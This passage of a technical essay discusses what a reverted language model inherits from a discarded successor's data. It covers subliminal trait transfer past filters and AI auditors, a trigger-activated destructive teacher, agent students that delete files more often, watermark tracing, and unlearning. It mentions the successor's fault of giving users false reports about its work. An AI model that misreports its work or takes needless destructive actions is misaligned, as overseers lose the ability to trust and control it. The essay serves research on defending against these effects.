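This explanation assumes that M0 could already do what M1 does, at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about how far that is true of models trained by RL. It matters after a revert because if M0 already has the skill, the developer can bring it out with many kinds of data or with more RL, but if it doesn't, M1's corpus may be the only remaining source of the skill.

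The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With a success rate of p per attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose M0 solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts and M1 in 70 per cent. M1 is 35 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but M0 has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. M0 could already solve the problem, and RL made it do so reliably. If M0's success rate were zero, more attempts would not help.

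*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to several model families and RL methods. It concluded that the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models were already present in their base models. It also found that RL narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The base models occasionally solved some problems that the RL-trained models no longer did.

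The test is less informative when k is very large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model could likewise reach a right answer through bad reasoning, which wouldn't show that it already had a skill for RL to bring out. The test is also a poor measure of practical usefulness, because a user who can't check the answers gains nothing from a model that is right once in 1,000 tries.

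*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard RL but disputes that it is a general limit. Ordinary RL can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds, but the paper argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of problems) can carry a model past this limit. To count as proof, the trained model must solve problems that the base model never solved in the same large number of attempts. If M1 came from such training, M0 would lack some of M1's solutions entirely.

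The scores that Sheng and colleagues report suggest that the answer depends on the task. The table shows the scores for their base model and for the RL specialist in each field.

| Model and tests | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, six mathematics tests | 36.2% | 56.8% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics specialist, same tests | 46.4% | 62.5% | 69.1% |
| Base model, Knights and Knaves | 2.1% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
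| Puzzle specialist, Knights and Knaves | 69.7% | 88.9% | 94.5% |

In mathematics, the base model with eight attempts beats the specialist with one, and the gap between the two models shrinks from 10.2 points to 4.5 as the number of attempts grows. Here RL seems mostly to have made existing solutions more frequent. On the puzzles, the base model solves fewer than half as many in 32 attempts as the specialist solves in one. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve the rest, but most of the solutions must have been very rare.

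Training on a single batch of rollouts still restored the puzzle skill, and more completely than the mathematics. So a skill doesn't have to be common in M0 for a small corpus to restore it. Knights and Knaves puzzles can all be solved by assuming that someone is truthful, following the consequences and starting again if they contradict each other. A few thousand solutions cover that procedure thoroughly, so with SFT the model only had to copy what RL had found by trial and error.

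A developer can find out which case applies before training anything by measuring M0's pass@k, with k at 100 or more, on problems that M1 usually solved. If M0 solves nearly all of them at least once, M1's corpus will mainly save compute, and deleting it will not keep the skill out of later models for long. If M0 solves few of them at first but a high share after retraining, that would mean the corpus had supplied the skill. To confirm this, the developer could train another copy of M0 on a different model's solutions to the same problems.

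### If the later model had more pretraining

All these restarts concern skills that a model gained after pretraining. The result would probably be different if M1 were better because of additional pretraining. Suppose M0 is a checkpoint from partway through pretraining and M1 is the same model after another 5 trillion tokens. M1 would have learned facts that were absent from M0's training data, and sampling from M0 would produce those facts only by luck.

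The corpus would then pass on roughly the facts it mentions. If M1 had learned a million new facts and its saved outputs contained 50,000 of them, M0 could recover at most 5 per cent, plus whatever it could infer from those. The share recovered could still be high on a reasoning test that needs no new knowledge. A developer who saw a share of 0.9 in mathematics and 0.1 on factual questions would have good reason to think M1's advantage came largely from pretraining.

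The developer could repair the loss by resuming pretraining from M0 on the original documents. But if M1 was better because it had more weights, this would not be enough, because M0 would have less room to store the facts. The developer would then have to train a larger model.

A low score on a factual test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, however. DeepSeek's checkpoints were all trained from the same base model, yet their SimpleQA scores range from 17.8 to 30.3 per cent. Dev1 had the lowest score, and RL aimed mainly at reasoning then raised it by more than ten points. That training can't have taught the model many of the facts in SimpleQA, so Dev1 must have known more than it could use. To find out why the retrained M0 improved, a developer could divide the test questions by whether the corpus contains the answer. If M0 improves equally on both groups, it has become better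 at using what it knew. If it improves only where the corpus contains the answer, it has learned the facts from M1.

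## Habits and flaws that pass through generated data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one style of answer. The company had already withdrawn that style, but its next model mentioned goblins even more often.

### The goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

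Most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The prompt accounted for only part of this. OpenAI compared answers from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures rose with the prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

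The company describes a loop that could spread such a habit:

1. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins.
2. RL makes these answers more likely, so more rollouts mention goblins.
3. The developer reuses rollouts as SFT examples.
4. SFT makes the word more likely again, including in answers that the reward never scored.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. Its SFT data contained many examples with goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In Codex, its programming product, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction telling the model not to mention the creatures.

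The audit shows that the reward favoured creature words, and the search shows that those words were in GPT-5.5's SFT data. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from Nerdy answers to all others from two rates that rose together, and writes only that the evidence "suggests" it. OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from them. GPT-5.5's own RL may also have used the Nerdy reward for a time.

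Retiring a personality, like retiring a model, leaves its rollouts in storage. OpenAI could search them for "goblin", but some traits have no distinctive word to search for.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a student that acquired its teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment goes as follows:

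1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of arbitrary numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining answers by SFT.

When researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

The preference must slightly change which numbers the teacher writes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal lies in the frequency of each number. They built new sequences by drawing each number at random, using the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's answers. These sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, a larger model family. The order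 and context of the numbers therefore matter more in OLMo.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher to love cats affects it much as a steering vector would. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. Training a student on numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers reversed the student's change along the vector's direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. They could not make Qwen2.5-7B love raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs with a steering vector, and it didn't learn to love them from a teacher's numbers either.

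The effect is inconsistent. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers with a system prompt meaningfully passed on simple preferences in only one of four models, and never passed on the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. The student may also end up with a slightly different trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers cities, animals and colours, found that preferences for similar things rise together, and that a related preference often rises more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a retrained M0 only for M1's exact fault could miss a related one.

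### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. If Δ is small,

teacher's outputs ≈ starting outputs + JΔ

Now the student, still at the starting weights, takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs. With a learning rate of η, its weights change by

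student's change = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ · (student's change) = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whether the outputs are numbers, code or prose. If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different J, and it would not be guaranteed to move in the teacher's direction.

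The guarantee covers the teacher's change as a whole but not each part of it. Suppose one weight controls a skill and another a fault, and training raised the teacher's first weight by 2 and its second by 1. If the stored outputs depend on the first weight minus the second, the student will raise its first weight and lower its second by the same amount. If that amount is 1, multiplying the teacher's change in each weight by the student's and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The sum is positive, as guaranteed, but the student has gained some of the skill and moved away from the fault.

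The argument also assumes that the teacher has moved only a little and that the student takes a single step. Real training breaks both assumptions, so *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the result as local, meaning it doesn't ensure that later steps stay aligned.

Researchers have tested these limits on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The student trains only on extra teacher outputs that have nothing to do with digits, yet it learns to recognize digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes this to an alignment that persists over many steps. But in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), raising the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the student's accuracy from about 50 per cent to chance, while the teacher remained about 95 per cent accurate. The paper attributes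 the drop to the teacher drifting so far from the shared starting weights that the student could no longer use its signal.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments with language models used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In place of a table of weights W₀, the model uses

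W₀ + (α / r) BA

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their rank, or width, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 contain 64,000 between them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect comes from LoRA. The team trained students on 10,000 number sequences at various LoRA ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, with weaker transfer at ranks on either side. Neither preference transferred with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt. Blank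 and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

That would be reassuring for a revert, since a large developer would probably train all of M0's weights. But in November Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that the comparison was flawed, because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate throughout and low ranks need a higher one. With the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, the rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the fully fine-tuned student.

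The fully fine-tuned student needed orders of magnitude more distinct sequences than a rank-2 student, and repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that anything that limits how freely a student can fit its data, including a larger dataset, pushes it towards a simple solution. Learning a preference for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than learning thousands of small shifts one by one.

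Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning. When transfer fails, the training method can be the reason. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama-3 models show little of the effect under the usual method, but do show it when researchers add extra tokens to the system prompt or train only the table that turns tokens into activations.

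DeepSeek's set of 800,000 samples was about 30 times as large as the cat dataset, and its samples were far longer, so a developer's corpus could plausibly contain enough data to pass on a trait. But the traits in such a corpus might be weaker, because the developer would not have used a system prompt to make the teacher express one trait in every answer.

### Students from other model families

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their own matched controls.

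| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
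| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect does not require shared starting weights, but it is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model. The starting weights in the table are a model's random weights before pretraining. Sharing only those strengthens the effect considerably in Pythia but not at all in OLMo. Some Pythia students also trained for so long that they became worse at ordinary language, which few developers would accept.

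The advantage of using the same model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the researchers had screened the text for bears. This happened partly because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even where no animal appeared, and the student could copy those probabilities directly. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Saved probabilities from M1 could therefore contain traces of a trait that a search of the accompanying text would miss.

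Ordinary prose can also pass traits between model families. Feng and colleagues studied a method called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A filter and an AI judge that knows the preference then remove every answer that seems to reveal it. Even students from other families still acquire the preference. Later work found that the text contained faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often identify, so the students may be doing ordinary learning from clues too subtle for the filter to catch.

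The teacher doesn't even have to write the text. In logit-linear selection, also in the study by Feng and colleagues, a model only chooses from existing pairs of answers. For each pair, with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the method computes

w = [log p(A) − log p(B), with the system prompt] − [log p(A) − log p(B), without it]

If the gap in log-probability is 2.0 with a prompt to love owls and 1.5 without it, w is the difference, 0.5. A student trained on the pairs with the highest w can acquire the preference. The experimenter selects for the trait on purpose here, and a model asked only to pick good examples might pass on much less of its character. Still, the result shows that selection alone can be enough to pass on a trait.

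### What this implies for a revert

M1 began as a copy of M0, so after a revert the teacher and student share all of M0's training as well as its random starting weights. By the argument above, training M0 on M1's text should move it towards M1, and could bring back some of M1's unwanted traits even if no sentence in C displays them. This is an inference, as nobody appears to have trained a model by RL, reverted to the earlier checkpoint, retrained it on cleaned text from the later one and checked whether a hidden fault returned.

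The nearest test is another experiment by Tang and colleagues. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia-160M's pretraining, made a teacher from each by giving a copy an animal preference, and trained every checkpoint on numbers from every teacher. Transfer was strong only when both teacher and student came from late in pretraining. With a late teacher, later students generally acquired more of the preference. In a similar set of pairings that used the teacher's probabilities, a student only 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost nothing from late teachers. An M0 that had finished pretraining would therefore probably be receptive. But these checkpoints differed in the amount of pretraining rather than in RL, and the model was tiny.

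Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two models of one family, helped predict the text of both, while OLMo's vectors made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. This hints that two models can go through different later training and still represent a trait in compatible ways.

There are also reasons to expect less transfer. A long RL run might move M1 outside the range where the argument holds, as happened to the digit networks. M1's fault, giving users false reports about its work, is also more complex than a fondness for cats. I expect some faults to return and others not to.

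### Deletion habits that survived a filter

An agent's most important faults are in its actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) created a teacher model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right action, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "delete", "wipe" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the remaining plans.

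The test gave the agent 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete, archive or flag something. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The student's rate varied widely across three training runs, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent.

Some of the increase was unrelated to deletion. The teacher wrote very short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this will sometimes choose the wrong action. To account for this, Dang and colleagues trained a control student whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions. This control student chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials. They then tested the agents in a simulated system where each action took effect, and let them investigate before acting.

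| Model | First action destructive | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The last two rows differ by 20 points in the first column and 23 in the second, which is the best estimate of how much passed to the student because the teacher had learned to delete.

Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. An AI auditor removed only one of the 1,200 plans left after filtering, and transfer did not fall. The actions in the plans were milder than the control teacher's, so copying them should have made the student more careful. The filter itself may explain part of the transfer, because it discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans and left an unusual selection of tasks. It can't explain all of it, because with models of 14 and 32 billion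 parameters the filter kept most of the data and the habit still passed.

All the students trained with LoRA, on an average of about 145 short plans, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of full fine-tuning on a large corpus. The habit also seemed to pass from Llama to Qwen, where the average deletion rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent, but one of the three Qwen students deleted less than before.

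*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried cleaning the data another way, by removing the examples that seemed most responsible for a trait. This sometimes worked well, but not reliably.

### Censorship that did not pass

In July 2026 the AI company CTGT reported a more reassuring result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens many topics sensitive to China's government.

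They tested for censorship with matched pairs of questions. One question asks about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, for instance, and its partner about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the score for the second question from the score for the first separates reluctance about China from reluctance about grim subjects in general. On 76 pairs about politics, the average scores were:

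| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| The same, trained on the teacher's reasoning | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

For this gap, the recovered share is about −0.04, which means the teacher passed on none of its selective censorship. CTGT has a commercial interest in the finding, because it promotes its own finance models on the same page and customers may worry about what such models inherit. But it has released the questions, scoring code and models, so others can repeat the test.

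The company's results are less surprising given that another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected reasoning, did just as well on financial questions as the copy trained on DeepSeek's. The student evidently needed little from DeepSeek to improve at finance, and may have picked up little from it at all.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Dang and colleagues mostly used the same model as teacher and student, which is when subliminal learning is strongest. The other experiment used GPT-OSS and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which come from different families. The tasks matter too, because managing files and accounts is close to deciding whether to delete them, while a financial calculation has little to do with the Great Leap Forward. Finally, the deleting teacher was generally inclined to delete, while DeepSeek censors only when a sensitive subject comes up.

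Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Dang and colleagues also tested a teacher that had learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. The result fits the idea that conditional behaviour transfers poorly when the training data never includes the condition, although they point out that the teacher may have learned the habit less firmly.

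A revert is closer to the deletion experiment on each of these points. M0 and M1 have the same ancestry, and C records false reports that M1 made during ordinary work. CTGT's result is a better guide for a company that copies a narrow skill from another developer's model.

### Whether safeguards pass as readily

A safeguard is usually conditional behaviour too. A model that refuses to help build a weapon should still help with nearly everything else. DeepSeek's political censorship is technically a safeguard of this kind, although many users would prefer not to have it. If the censorship fails to pass through financial data, a refusal to assist with cyberattacks will probably fail to as well.

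The way developers build a corpus makes this worse. Suppose M1 refuses one in 500 programming requests as dangerous. A checker that keeps only working programs will discard every refusal, so C will contain M1's programs but no examples of requests it refused. The order of training can have the same effect. DeepSeek added its reward for harmless answers in the last stage of making R1, after collecting the 600,000 solutions it used to retrain its base model.

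A general tendency to be cautious seems to pass more easily than a rule. Dang and colleagues also tested students of the teacher that had learned to take reversible actions. On tasks that called for deletion, these students chose a reversible action in 82.7 per cent of trials, compared with 1.0 per cent for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from their training data, so they may have learned this by imitating those examples. Choosing reversible actions also made them worse at the task, since deletion was the correct action.

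A student may keep its existing safeguards even when it acquires a bad habit. When instructions explicitly forbade destruction, students in nearly every configuration destroyed something in at most 3 per cent of trials, although one configuration reached 14.1 per cent. M0 might likewise keep its pre-revert safeguards while gaining M1's skills. If the developer had strengthened M1's safeguards because M1 was more capable, M0 could end up with most of M1's ability but only the older, weaker safeguards. To pass on the newer ones, the developer would have to deliberately include M1's refusals in the training data, along with similar requests that M1 rightly accepted.

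## Finding and removing a discarded model's data

To keep M1's influence out of M0, a developer first has to find the data M1 generated. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) separates methods that preserve the provenance of data from methods that infer it. Records are more reliable than inference, but the developer has to start keeping them before the revert.

### Records kept at creation

A useful record for a file of solutions would list the checkpoint that wrote them, the source of the problems, the program that checked the answers and the date. It would also show whether the model wrote, rewrote, selected or scored the material. Each record lists the files and models used, so the records together form a graph. To find C, a program starts at M1 and collects everything that depends on it, directly or through other files.

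In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for public datasets used after pretraining. Most new open datasets rework older ones, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025), so the chains of sources are long. The researchers started with 83 popular datasets. Language models extracted each dataset's sources, and the evidence for them, from web pages, papers and blog posts about it, then did the same for every source. People checked the doubtful cases. The graph has 430 datasets and 971 links.

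It shows that material can pass from one dataset to another unnoticed. Two of the datasets contained 79 and 58 per cent of the test problems in Omni-MATH. A third, Caco-1.3M, drew on both and so contained 38 per cent of the problems, although its creators had not included the test directly. M1's solutions could reach a later training set in the same way.

These links remain after text is rewritten, even though rewriting can prevent a search for matching text from finding it. But Li, Shang and colleagues can't recover a source that nobody documented. A company's own logs should be more complete than public documentation, though they still won't record cases such as an engineer pasting M1's answer into a test file.

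The graph can also return too much. If M1 corrected the spelling in one of the 200 files behind a dataset, the whole dataset counts as a descendant. The records therefore need to show how much M1 contributed.

### Watermarks and the traces they leave

Where records are missing, a watermark can identify M1's text, provided M1 was already adding one when it wrote. A watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens that a program can detect with a secret key. One common scheme works like this:

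1. Before each token, the software combines the previous two tokens with the key to pick a quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list.
2. It raises the logits of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model chooses them more often.
3. To test a text, a detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens.

In 100 tokens of ordinary text, about 25 will be green. The chance of 50 or more is below one in ten million.

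Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student picks up a weak form of this bias from its training data. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. The table gives the p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the student had never trained on watermarked text.

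| What the tester has | Watermarked share of the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The training text and the student's weights | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The training text, but only the student's answers | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The student's weights, but not the training text | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only the student's answers | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A developer checking its own models is usually in the situation described in the first row. It can feed M1's text into a suspect model and check whether the model's top prediction at each position is green more often than expected by chance.

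A student can copy watermarked phrases from the prompt without having trained on them, so the test has to exclude such repeats. Before the researchers excluded them, the test based on answers gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student that had trained on no watermarked data.

Further training weakens the trace. When 10 per cent of the data carried the watermark, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), students that had learned to write watermarked text lost that ability after fine-tuning on normal text, though this is a more demanding test because the watermark has to show in the student's ordinary writing. The trace also nearly vanished when the watermark's green lists were based on the previous four tokens instead of two, even in a student trained entirely on watermarked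 text.

More recently, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested reasoning traces. Their watermark gives every token v a pseudo-random number R_v between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over possible keys, this selects each token exactly as often as the model would have. The watermark shows only where the model is uncertain. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and random numbers of 0.5 and 0.95. Their values are 0.46 and 0.60, so the less likely token wins. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the values would be 0.50 and 0.006, and the likelier token would win easily. Text that leaves the model little choice, such as routine calculation, therefore carries little of the watermark.

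The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model write traces for 5,000 mathematics problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the 2,352 watermarked traces that passed their checks. The student's score on GSM8K rose from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent, while a student trained on unwatermarked traces scored 75.5 per cent. A test for the watermark in the student, over more than a million tokens, gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

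Single documents are harder to classify than whole models. On questions in five languages, with answers averaging 150 tokens, the detector caught 63.3 per cent of watermarked responses at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Suppose a developer has 10 million similar documents, of which M1 wrote 100,000. At those rates, the detector would flag 63,300 of M1's documents and 9,900 others, and miss 36,700. A thousand traces can be enough to bring out a reasoning skill, so the missed documents could still be enough to do so.

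### Text without a watermark

General detectors of model-written text try to tell machines from people. After a revert the developer has to tell M1 from M0 and from every other model it uses, which is harder because M1 grew out of M0. The two models themselves could supply the evidence:

evidence = sum over tokens of (log p_M1 − log p_M0)

For text that M1 wrote, the average value of this sum is the number of tokens times the per-token KL divergence between the models. If the divergence is 0.01, a 1,000-token trace gives an average sum of 10, which multiplies the odds that M1 wrote it by about 22,000. A 50-token answer gives 0.5, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6. The estimate assumes that the developer still has the prompt and that nobody has edited the text.

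This method needs M1's weights, so the developer should scan its stored data before deleting the weights. The error rate will depend on the length of the texts and how much M1 differs from M0. The developer can measure the error rate by running the method on documents whose author it already knows.

A membership inference test instead examines a trained model for signs that particular texts were in its training data. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that such tests work without a watermark only if the tester knows the texts and has the model's weights. A developer meets both conditions if it still has C and is testing one of its own models.

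### Influence without M1's own words

Rewriting a model's output removes much of the evidence of its origin. For example, M1 might solve a problem, a second model tidy the solution, and a third translate it. Each rewrite replaces M1's tokens and so removes its watermark. The order of the reasoning may survive, and when Li, Cao and colleagues damaged traces in different ways, that order seemed to matter most. Only a lineage record would reliably connect the final text to M1.

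When M1 only filtered human-written pages, the pages contain no M1 tokens to detect. To undo its selection, the developer must have another model or people choose again from the original pages. The developer can't do this without the pages M1 rejected, so it should keep them, or at least a list of where to find them.

Other models may already have trained on C. The watermark test can reveal this in a language model but not in a reward model, which writes no text. Each of these models may also have generated data, so a complete search has to trace that data too, including any made after M1 left service.

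The developer has least control over text that users have published. M1's answers may be on thousands of websites, and a later crawl will collect them. A crawl from before M1's first use avoids the problem but becomes more out of date over time. A watermark would help, because the detector in *TextSeal* looks for marked passages within longer documents and still detected them with confidence when they made up about a tenth of the text. Without a watermark, the developer would have to judge each page by its date and style, and would probably discard many pages that contain no text from M1.

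### Deleting, filtering and unlearning

If M0 has not yet trained on C, the developer can simply delete C and continue from M0. Once a model has trained on it, complete removal takes three steps:

1. Find the first point at which the training data included anything from C.
2. Load the last checkpoint from before that point.
3. Delete C and repeat the rest of the training without it.

Suppose M1's rewritten web pages entered a 10-trillion-token pretraining run after 6 trillion tokens, and the last checkpoint before that was at 5.8 trillion. The developer has to repeat 4.2 trillion tokens, or 42 per cent of the run. If the pages were in the mixture from the start, it has to repeat the whole run.

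LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes a way to limit how much a developer must retrain. The developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines them. If some of the data later proves unusable, only the models trained on it need replacing. Merging specialist models could offer a similar advantage if the developer keeps each specialist's data separate.

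Filtering is less wasteful because it removes only the objectionable part of C and keeps most of the useful data. The developer defines the fault, searches for examples, removes them and trains M0 on the rest. OpenAI did this when it filtered creature words out of its training data. But the deletion habit that Dang and colleagues studied persisted even after a filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion. The developer therefore has to test the retrained model for the fault, because data that looks clean can still carry it.

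Unlearning changes a model that has already trained on the data. The developer collects a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. One method, gradient difference, trains the model to reduce

loss = L_retain − L_forget

where each L is the ordinary training loss on that set. The model gets worse at predicting the forget set while the other term protects its remaining skills. A second method pushes the model's probabilities on the forget set towards uniform, so that its predictions there carry no information. A third disrupts the model's internal activations on that material.

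All three methods are quick and can work with small forget and retain sets. However, they tend to hide a skill instead of removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring the skill back.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that unlearning is much harder to undo if the developer then distils the unlearned model into a fresh one.

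They first tested whether changing a model's outputs was enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A student with random starting weights learned to match the oracle in the same way.

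Next they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the oracle, which had never known Korean. So two models can give the same outputs and still differ in what they can quickly relearn. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

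An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues used each of the three unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted skill. They then distilled each resulting model into a fresh student of the same size, using the teacher's full probabilities. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

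Results depended on how well the first step had worked. In arithmetic, the method that flattens probabilities left accuracy at 80 per cent on the skills to keep and 1.3 per cent on the skills to remove. With the method that disrupts activations, those figures were 62 and 6.8 per cent, and the student relearned the removed skills more easily.

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining, so the researchers also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

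damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α removes more of the hidden skill but makes the repair take longer.

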